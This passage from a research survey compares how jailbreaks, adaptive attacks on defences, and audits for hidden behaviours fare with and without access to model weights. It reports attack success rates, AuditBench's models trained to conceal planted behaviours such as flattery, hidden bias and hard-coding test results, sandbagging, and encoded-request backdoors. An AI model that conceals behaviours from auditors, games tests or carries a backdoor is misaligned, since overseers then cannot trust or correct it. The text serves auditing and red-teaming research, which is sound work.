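| Open model used to prepare the attacks | Access used | OpenAI model | Google model | Anthropic model |
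|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Gradients | GPT-4 Turbo: 8% | Gemini 2 Flash: 4% | – |
| Several small models together | Word probabilities | GPT-4 Turbo: 22% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 51% | – |
| Qwen3-4B (attacks on agents) | Gradients | GPT-5: under 2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: up to 7.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: under 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Attention | o4-mini: 64% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 71% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompts only | GPT-5: 70% | Gemini 3 Flash: 70% | Claude Opus 4.7: 17.5% |
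| Qwen2.5-14B | Gradients | GPT-4.1: up to 36% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: up to 43.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: up to 25.5% |

The teams used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, so small differences between rows mean little. Anthropic's models resisted best in every study that compared the three companies, which matches the results of Gray Swan's competitions. None of these rates is for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that FAR.AI failed to break, so how well attacks transfer to the best defended closed models remains largely unmeasured.

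Optimising an attack harder against the open model can make it transfer less well. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of their search, one aimed at the most successful attacks and one at inputs where small changes had a large effect on the model's behaviour. The first generally did better on the model it was optimised against, but the second did better on every model the team transferred the attacks to. On GPT-4.1, attacks from the first succeeded 23% of the time and those from the second 36%. Nurlanov and colleagues found that longer strings worked better on the open model and worse on closed ones. Detailed access to one model's internals seems to lead a search towards quirks of that model, which are of little use against other models.

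### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Researchers expected gradients to matter because, with image classifiers (systems that label pictures), simple gradient programs found misleading images far more reliably than people could. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions, reports that such programs have not had the same advantage with language models. Unlike images, which can change by tiny amounts, text changes by whole tokens, and a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.

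Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of old attacks or running a standard attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

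| Attacker | Access used | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | Full weights | 1 | 96% |
| A language model trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards | Outputs and word probabilities | 4 | 98% to 100% on three, over 80% on the other |
| A search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts | Outputs, plus the confidence scores of any filter | 8 | Over 90% on most, 71% on the strongest |
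| More than 500 people in an online contest | Outputs, including the agent's reasoning and actions | 8 | At least one success in every scenario compared |

Only the gradient attack needed the weights, and the team used it on just one defence, where reinforcement learning did slightly better (98%). A developer could give outsiders word probabilities without publishing the model, although anyone who runs their own copy already has them. Contestants saw what a user of an agent might see.

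Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work directly with text. Their own results can't show that gradient attacks are unreliable, because GCG succeeded in the one case where they tried it. They base the judgement more on their wider experience and on the computation required. They note that GCG normally sends the model 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

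The evidence about people is stronger. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison gives people an advantage, since hundreds of them could try a scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who each attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

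The automated search also attacked open and closed models that had no added defence. It succeeded on every task against the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries, and against the open Llama 3.3 70B, with a median of 14. Against the closed GPT-5 mini, it succeeded on 75% of tasks, and a typical success took 58 queries. The search did not use model weights, even for Llama, whose weights are available.

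### Whether the gradients were necessary

Several of these teams tested whether gradients helped on the open model itself. With equal computing, Nurlanov and colleagues got a 42% success rate on Llama 2 from random changes and 45% from GCG, a difference within the margin of error. Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient in GCG with random choices and did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time on two kinds of agent task, compared with 25% for GCG. So GCG finds strings that people would be unlikely to write, but finding them doesn't require gradients.

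Hofer and colleagues also compared GCG, which uses gradients, with a prompt-only method in which one language model writes attacks and revises them after seeing the agent's response. On Qwen3-4B, the prompt-only method succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 24%. Finding an attack for a single task took about 0.6 hours with the prompt-only method and 1.5 hours with GCG. Finding one meant to work on many tasks took 2.4 hours with the prompt-only method and 21.9 hours with GCG.

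The team then ran the prompt-only method directly on GPT-5. Its attacks worked about 5% of the time, while GCG strings carried over from open models worked less than 1% of the time. Four separate searches per task produced at least one working attack for 30% of the tasks. An attacker with an ordinary account did better by attacking GPT-5 directly than by preparing on an open model with full access to its internals. However, the open models in this test were very small, and the prompt-only method used GPT-5 to write its attacks.

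Together, these results suggest that using gradients is a resource-intensive way to find failures that people and programs can also find with prompts. Open models are still useful for practice, as they were for the gpt-oss teams, because attackers don't risk losing an account.

Open-weight models can also be used to write the attacks. Wu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-14B on about 100,000 examples to write their starting prompts. Nasr and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning attacker from a closed model that had no safety training, which few people outside a large AI company could obtain. Publicly sold closed models sometimes refuse to write attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, 37% of its searches ended with an empty attack until they changed its instructions and scoring. An open model with its refusals removed would avoid that problem, but the attacker's ability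 also matters. Attacks meant to work on many tasks succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B when GPT-5 wrote them, and 11% when GPT-5 mini did.

As with gpt-oss, access to internals has more clearly helped explain why attacks work. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a string is more likely to transfer if it pushes a model's activations further from the pattern associated with refusing. Developers of closed models can measure this effect in their own models, which might help them judge which newly published strings to worry about.

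The gradient attacks described here were all developed on open models with at most 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published models many times larger, with abilities closer to those of the best closed models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking research, lists the computation needed for the search among the main limits of gradient methods, and larger models need more of it. Attacks developed on the largest open models might transfer better than the ones tested so far, but few researchers outside well-funded laboratories could afford to test this.

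## Audits of the same model with and without access to its internals

Anyone searching for a jailbreak can tell when they have succeeded, because the model answers a question it should have refused. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour, such as slanting political answers, doesn't know in advance what to look for and may never send a prompt that triggers it. Access to the weights should help more in this case, because the cause of the behaviour is in the weights even when the model's answers look normal.

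Several teams tested this in 2026 by giving auditors different kinds of access to the same models, so that only the access varied.

### How AuditBench works

The broadest of these experiments is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers trained copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

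The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing how PRISM-4 behaved. Many of the resulting models described their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The team therefore collected these admissions with an automated attacker, rewrote them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. A stronger form of this concealment training also penalised the original admissions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of concealment training produced 56 models.

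The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the audited model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model decided whether any of them was right. Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, particularly for behaviours that are common among chatbots, such as flattery.

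Sheshadri and colleagues then repeated the audit, giving the agent one of 12 additional tools each time. Counting chat alone, they tested 13 configurations. They ran each one 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

### What the tools added

| What the agent had besides chat | Access required | Success rate on all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
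| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Ordinary conversation | 30.9% |
| One of three ways to control the raw input | Raw input format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model generating many varied inputs | Raw input format | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Honesty steering, which pushes the model's activations towards honest answers | Activations | 22.3% |

Of the five tools that read or altered the model's internals, honesty steering performed worst. Another steering method used a direction derived from prompts that had led models to admit their behaviour. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into features with short labels, and the logit lens shows which words the model ranks as most likely partway through its computation. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

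The average effect of these five tools depended on how the team had trained the model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Concealment training | Five internal tools, on average | Text completion with generated inputs, the best tool overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same as chat | Modest gain |
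| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

Internal tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest group, none of the 12 tools helped much and nine did worse than chat. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial model with an accidental flaw, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing auditing tools on many kinds of model. The very high scores for text completion are partly due to the experiment's design. The tool has a model continue raw text, and these models had been trained on documents that taught them to write about PRISM-4 in exactly that form.

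A tool can make an audit worse by wasting the agent's limited effort. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent effort investigating them. An agent that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as one without them. Petri still helped the agent find some behaviours. The agent identified a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 with chat alone, but for a strong concern for animal welfare the figures were 37 and 60.

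The agent sometimes missed evidence that was available to it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of looking for cheating. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable auditor might make better use of such clues.

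### Opposition to AI regulation

In one case, a tool made a large difference. The team had trained a model on documents to make it sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, and had given it the weaker concealment training. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
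| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Prefilling with generated inputs | 15 |
| Text completion with generated inputs | 15 |

With the sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until it found that the scepticism applied to AI in particular. This is a weight-aided finding, because the agent needed the internals to choose the topic but confirmed the behaviour in ordinary conversation. Anyone who already suspected a bias about AI regulation could have found it by asking the model.

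This was one of the 12 models, out of 56, on which the team had developed its tools, so the tools may have done better on it than on an unfamiliar model. The result was different for a behaviour outside the development set, special treatment of Anthropic researchers. Chat rarely uncovered it, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

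### What "black-box" means in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues call their three best tools black-box because none of them reads the model's internals. They still require more than a chat window, because all three need control over the raw text that the model receives:

- Prefilling writes the opening words of the model's answer.
- User persona sampling opens a user's turn and lets the model write what the user says next.
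- Text completion drops the conversation format and has the model continue raw text.

This is grey-box access under the definitions Charnock and colleagues use. An auditor who relied on it could not call the result a prompt-only finding, even though no one inspected the weights.

"Prompts alone" can therefore refer to very different levels of access. An auditor limited to ordinary conversation found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs, while one who controlled the raw format and had help generating inputs found it in 58.0%. People who run their own copy of a model always control the raw format, but a company that hosts a model can grant or withdraw that control. DeepSeek's API grants part of it, and FAR.AI used that access for one of its jailbreaks of V4-Pro. This gives companies a reason to withhold it from the public even if they offer it to auditors.

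When the agent lacked a good supply of inputs and had to write its own, it did no better with control over the raw format than with chat. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

No configuration in AuditBench combined the input generator with ordinary chat messages, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the generator and how much from the format. Petri is the closest equivalent, but its 106 standard instructions mostly concern situations in which a model could commit sabotage, a poor match for behaviours like flattery. A better generator might take an auditor with an ordinary API account well above 35.5%, so that figure is a poor estimate of the most that outsiders could find in a closed model.

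### Newer tools with more access

Two later tools show that internal access can help auditors more than AuditBench's first results suggested. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter also worked on models trained in quite different ways. On AuditBench's models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool in the paper's comparison and 44% with the best earlier tool that used internals. AuditBench's current figure for text completion is 58.0%, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one point.

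The adapter's other results may matter more to companies that sell fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests when the request and answer were encoded, but otherwise behaved normally. A company checking such training examples from a customer might see nothing wrong. With the adapter, seven of the nine models revealed at least once that they would comply with harmful requests, though none mentioned the encoding. The adapter did less well on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. That model described 16 of its 52 learned habits, up from 2 without the adapter, but never stated the aim behind them.

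Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, improved the honesty steering that had performed poorly. AuditBench's version changed the activations for every token by the same amount, while theirs changes only those on the dishonest side of a boundary, which leaves the rest of the model's behaviour more intact. With the improved steering, the agent identified 80% to 90% of the behaviours planted through documents, about twice the rate they cite for AuditBench's version. This roughly matched text completion, which had scored 82.6% and 86.6% on the same two groups of models. Herbster and colleagues did not test the models that had learned from conversations, where AuditBench's tools were weakest.

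Outsiders can't use either tool on a closed model, because both change what happens inside it. The developer can, and so could an evaluator working on the developer's servers.

Another method needs much less access to the model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, collected AuditBench models' answers to ordinary chat requests, together with the probabilities of the 20 likeliest next tokens at each step. They then trained fresh copies of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate these outputs. When asked directly about their behaviour, the original models described their hidden behaviour 22% of the time on average and the copies 65%. With two less direct sets of instructions, the rates rose from 7% for the originals to 40% for the copies, and from 4% to 16%. An auditor that saw three answers to the direct question identified at least the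 topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the originals.

Prasanna and colleagues think the copies learned the behaviour faster than they learned to conceal it. The copies' admission rates are the highest each reached during training, so they are somewhat inflated. But a control makes it unlikely that the method itself produces the admissions. Copies trained on a model with no planted behaviour rarely described one, doing so at rates of at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours and 16.5% for the other two.

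The method depends on having the right starting model. When the team trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same answers, most of the gain disappeared, probably because its base model differed from the original's. Outsiders mostly cannot use the method on Claude or GPT, because only Anthropic and OpenAI have those base models. The method might reveal a flaw in a hosted product that one company built by fine-tuning another company's open-weight model, if the API returns word probabilities.

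### Behaviours that nobody planted

Each AuditBench model was an ordinary model trained to have one narrow behaviour, and that kind of training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead studied odd behaviour that open-weight models already showed in response to real users' requests. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", misled it. When the team renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

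The team turned many such experiments into a test. An AI system read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then had to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some versions could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in plain language. None of the tools improved the predictions on either model tested, whether the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, also without success.

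The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The plain-language tool's output stated this link for 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour. Editing the prompt and counting the results shows directly whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and requires only the ability to send prompts. A full investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2.

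This result is consistent with the success of internal tools on the AI regulation model. The agent auditing that model needed a hint about which topic to explore, whereas Karvonen and colleagues told the predictor which behaviour to consider. They also barred it from altering the activations, so they did not test steering.

Auditing a model through prompts works best when the model gives its reasons. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on which answer to pick, so any reasoning the models wrote came from their earlier training. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models three times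 each, starting from ten examples of biased answers.

For each model, the team measured how often its written reasoning explicitly relied on the patient's sex, age or race. The correlation between this rate and the success of prompt-only audits was 0.79. Internal tools helped with some biases but not others. All three tools the team tried helped with racial bias, which auditors found most easily overall, but honesty steering made audits of age bias worse.

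The correlation doesn't prove that the stated reasoning caused the audits to succeed, but an auditor would probably notice a bias that the model states. Auditors therefore have a reason to want the full reasoning of closed models, since a company that shows only a summary may remove the evidence that makes prompt-only audits work. Prompt-only audits can also fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that outputs alone did not let auditors reliably identify the models that were concealing their abilities.

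### Reading the weights directly

Backdoors provide the strongest theoretical case for examining weights, because an auditor is unlikely to guess the trigger that sets one off. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites 2024 work showing that an attacker can use cryptography to build a backdoor that no efficient search will set off. Reading activations has a similar weakness, because they look normal unless the trigger is present. An auditor can examine the weights without the trigger, because they don't change with the input.

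Kabra and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny networks. The training examples included networks with harmless defects but none with backdoors. When tested on distinguishing backdoored networks from clean ones, the model scored 0.93 on a common type of backdoor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and 0.81 on a wider range of attacks, including some designed to leave little trace.

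The networks had only about 2,000 weights each. When set to catch 94% of the common backdoors, the method also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one model in a hundred had such a backdoor, an auditor would have to investigate about 20 false alarms for each real case. The team did not test the method on cryptographic backdoors, and expects that detecting them would require a system that can run parts of the network's computation.

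More capable general-purpose models can read larger files without special training, though not deeply. In November 2026 a team at the Alan Turing Institute gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of pairs of language models as plain text, and no way to run code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports how often it picked the bad model in each pair.

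| What made one of the two bad | Correct choices by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poisoned data added in further training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that made the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

The poisoned models, which had 190 million weights, wrote gibberish whenever their input contained a certain keyword. Astra never identified the keyword or the behaviour. In the 10 runs where it always chose correctly, it noticed that a few rare tokens had trained values in one model and untouched values in the other, and wrongly took those tokens to be the trigger. Seven correct choices out of 10 could easily be luck, and the results for backdoored adapters are no better than guessing.

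Astra also had advantages that a real auditor would lack. It knew that one of the two models was bad, and it could compare the two. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has only that model, and no clean copy exists. Goworek and colleagues expect that access to programming tools would help. They describe their work as a three-day study with few runs.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested that idea by training small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planting a relationship in some of them, such as a sharp rise in risk above a certain laboratory value. Without tools, Astra found the relationship reliably in networks of 353 weights and unreliably in networks of 3,457. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

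Some of those calculations used the weights, while others were limited to the network's predictions for made-up patients. Both kinds did equally well, and each also found, in three attempts out of three, a group of patients whose risk the network had learned to underestimate. Liu and Yang conclude that being able to run many calculations mattered, but access to the weights did not.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, used data on real stroke patients and models that Astra could only query. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and all three failures involved the same model. A program written for the purpose found every flaw. Astra also reported many other problems, but 60% of the 1,089 that the researchers could check failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but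 small. The researchers gave Astra the weights for only two models, neither of which had a planted flaw, and its descriptions of those models were barely more accurate than without the weights.

These results probably don't carry over to large language models. The clinical models took between 11 and 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, so a program could test them systematically. A language model accepts any text, and a trigger could be any phrase. Querying works worst in that situation, but so far reading the weights has worked poorly there too. Llama 3.3 70B has nearly two million times as many weights as the largest network in Liu and Yang's first study.

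Astra was also asked to repair the network that underestimated deaths, which requires changing the weights. When it had to find the affected patients itself, without running calculations, it chose the wrong group in all three attempts. When told which group to correct and how much change elsewhere was acceptable, it removed between 77% and 88% of the error. On a related repair in which Astra could run calculations, a simple program did slightly better than Astra in 0.2 seconds.

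## Discovery rates and duplicate findings across the cases

AuditBench hid a known number of behaviours, so it could calculate the share that each auditor found. Nobody knows how many flaws a commercial model has. The public record shows only how many failures people found and, in some cases, how long they searched.

The table lists searches with fairly good records. Severity is as each source described it, because testers don't share a common scale.

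| Model | Weights | Who searched | Effort | First finding | Severity | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | Closed | 183 active bounty participants | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | Partial answers about weapons | Prompts |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public challenge | Closed | 339 people | About 3,700 hours | After the fifth day | Universal, chemical weapons | Prompts, with immediate grading |
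| GPT-5 | Closed | At least three groups of security researchers | Not reported | Within a day | Petrol bomb instructions | Prompts |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | UK AISI | Six hours | Six hours | Universal, hacking | Prompts, perhaps with details of the safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | Bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | – | Prompts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | UK AISI | A little over two days | Within a few hours | Single questions about hacking | Prompts, perhaps with details of the safeguards |
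| Grok 4.5 | Closed | FAR.AI | 1,000 random combinations | Not timed; $58 per jailbreak | Universal in at least one domain | Prompts |
| Two unnamed models | Not stated | UK AISI | 10 minutes and over seven hours | Same as effort | Universal, biology | Not stated |
| 22 models in Gray Swan's 2025 competition | Both | Almost 2,000 people | 1.8 million attempts | Not reported | Single broken rules | Prompts |
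| gpt-oss-20b | Open | University of Chicago's XLab | About 15 hours | Not reported | Worked on about 85% of harmful requests | Prompts |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | FAR.AI | 3.5 hours for three jailbreaks | 15 minutes | Worked on 98–100% of requests in every domain | Prompts, and in one case the start of the answer |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | One tester | Ten hours and under $500 | Not reported | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% | Retraining |

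### Rates per attempt and per hour

A discovery rate is the number of findings divided by effort. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts only unique, validated vulnerabilities, a stricter rule than most of these searches used. Gray Swan's entrants had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or one in 29. But 44 target behaviours on 22 models make only 968 combinations, an average of about 64 successes each. Counting each combination once would remove more than 98% of the successes.

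Rates per hour are less certain because most of them depend on one finding or none. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, or 0.27 per 1,000 hours. If findings arrive at random at a steady average rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.007 to 1.5 per 1,000 hours.

A search that finds nothing still sets an upper limit on the discovery rate. If testers found an average of three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, they would have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The Fable 5 bounty is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours.

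| Search | What counted | Findings | Hours | Findings per 1,000 hours | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | Universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | 0.27 | 0.007–1.5 |
| Public challenge | Passing all eight questions by any method | 4 | 3,700 | 1.1 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Prototype classifiers | Universal jailbreak | 0 | 4,720 | 0 | Up to 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 bounty | High-risk attack | 1 | 1,736 | 0.6 | 0.015–3.2 |
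| Fable 5 bounty | Universal jailbreak | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI | Universal jailbreak | 1 | 6 | 167 | 4–615 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, FAR.AI | Jailbreak that worked in every domain | 3 | 3.5 | 857 | 177–2,064 |

The ranges in the last two rows account for testers stopping once they succeeded. FAR.AI's times cover only the three jailbreaks it reported, so counting any hours it spent on failed attempts would lower the rate.

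The Fable 5 bounty can't show that Fable 5 was harder to break than the model in the public challenge of February 2025. Universal jailbreaks are so rare that 1,000 hours is a short search, and the bounty's upper limit of three per 1,000 hours is above the whole range estimated for the challenge. Anthropic would have needed about 11,000 hours without a universal jailbreak to lower that limit to the challenge's measured rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours.

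The Poisson ranges also assume that the hours are correct. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 4,720 hours for the prototype test, and using the low end of their range, 3,242 hours, raises the upper limit from about 0.6 to 0.9 per 1,000 hours. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because everyone who finished the public challenge did so in its last two days.

Whose hours are counted makes a larger difference. The challenge's winners needed about 50 hours each on average, which works out to about 20 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, more than 70 times the rate for all participants. The higher rate applies to someone who already has the skill to succeed, and the lower one to a challenge open to the public.

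UK AISI's comparison of two models released six months apart has a similar weakness, because it relies on a single time for each model. Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, but if each time came from one search with a constant chance of success, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. That assumption fits the ten-minute test poorly, since the tester applied an attack that was already public, but the wide range still shows that two single times can establish little.

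### Why the rates can't be ranked

The ranges for the public challenge and UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 don't overlap, so luck doesn't explain the difference. But the testers and the requests also differed, so the results don't show that GPT-5.5 was hundreds of times easier to break. UK AISI's testers are professionals with private tools, while many of the challenge's participants were presumably trying a difficult task for the first time. One test covered hacking and the other covered chemical weapons, which developers usually guard against more heavily.

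A discovery rate depends on what counts as success. Counting everyone who passed all eight questions in the challenge, whether with one jailbreak or several, gives four findings instead of one. In the Gray Swan competition, breaking a single rule once was enough, so its rate of one in 29 can't be compared directly with a rate of universal jailbreaks. Converting between the two would require knowing how many minor successes typically lead to a universal jailbreak.

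The defences also differed. The prototype classifiers refused 44% of ordinary traffic, while DeepSeek V4-Pro had little protection against FAR.AI beyond its own training. Money may also have affected how hard people tried. All four finishers in the public challenge succeeded after Anthropic introduced a prize, though they may have needed that much time anyway.

Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's four biology bounties can't appear in the table of rates because OpenAI has released neither the hours spent nor the findings. If companies tend to publish when their safeguards hold up, the published rates for closed models will be lower than the true rates. FAR.AI and other outsiders have the opposite incentive when they test open-weight models, because a successful jailbreak attracts more attention than a failed one.

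### Deciding when two findings are the same

Discovery rates can't show whether people without a model's weights would have found the same flaws. Answering that requires counting duplicate findings. Each finder would record the access they used, the least access needed to reproduce the failure, and the date. Researchers could then count how often other people, using only prompts, later found a failure that someone had already found using the weights.

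The prompt-only team would have to find each failure without knowing that anyone else had. Reproducing a known finding would not count, because weight-aided failures can by definition be triggered with a prompt, and anyone who knows the prompt can do it. Comparing the discovery dates would also show how much time access to the weights saved. If the prompt-only team found most of the same failures a month later, the weights had helped find them a month sooner.

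Someone also has to decide whether two findings are the same, which is hard even for ordinary software. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) asked AI models to find six known flaws and told them which file to examine for each. GPT-5.5 found two of the six. It also found a third real flaw while working on the wrong task, so its score is two or three out of six, depending on whether that finding counts.

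In a similar test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) counted a report as matching a known flaw only if it identified the same faulty code, underlying cause, attack conditions and effect. Jailbreaks can't be matched this way, because nobody can point to a faulty line in a model's weights. Two people might use the same trick in different words, or different tricks to get the same answer.

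Comparing jailbreaks across models is even harder. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models with one billion parameters, three trained from scratch on each of 25 datasets. They gave all the models the same safety training and measured how often each complied with 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

Two copies of one pretrained model, given the same safety examples in different orders, failed on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984). Two models trained from scratch on the same data, but with different random starting points, had a correlation of 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779. In 27% of pairs, the best of 91 attack templates on one model was still the best after a new training run.

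The prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on another trained on the same data. So a strong jailbreak usually remains fairly strong, though it may no longer be the strongest. These results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. If they do, a list of the best jailbreaks for one open-weight model would be more accurate for that model and models built on it than for the developer's next model. Some jailbreaks do work across versions, as FAR.AI found when it reused a DeepSeek V3.2 jailbreak on V4-Pro.

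### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

The overlap between two teams' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second. The estimated total, including flaws already found, is the number the first team found times the number the second team found, divided by the number both found.

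In a hypothetical example, two teams search the same model using only prompts. Team A finds 40 flaws and Team B finds 30, including 12 that Team A also found. Team B found 30% of Team A's flaws, so its 30 findings are probably about 30% of all the flaws, which gives an estimated total of 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12). Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so about 42 would remain undiscovered.

Giving a third team access to the weights would help show what that access adds. Suppose Team C finds 50 flaws. If they come from the pool of flaws that prompts can reach, Team B should have found about 30% of them, or 15. If Team B had found only five, Team C would probably have used the weights to find flaws that people using prompts seldom find. The three teams would need similar skill and equal time, and none could see the others' results.

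The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If Teams A and B had eight flaws in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75. A stricter rule for matching findings lowers the overlap and so raises the estimate, which is one reason to agree on the rule before the search begins.

The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 50 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and a team has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. Two teams would each find about 50 flaws, with 32 or 33 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 77 instead of 250. The overlap would be almost entirely easy flaws, which would make the search look nearly complete.

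Software flaws vary this much in how hard they are to find. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and built their test from 95 flaws that AISLE's tools had discovered. They had ten small AI models each search four times for the flaws in files known to contain them. With some added background on the code, each model found between 38 and 65 flaws. All ten found the same 21 and missed the same 11. If the flaws had been equally easy to find and the models had worked independently, the expected number in each of these groups would have been below one.

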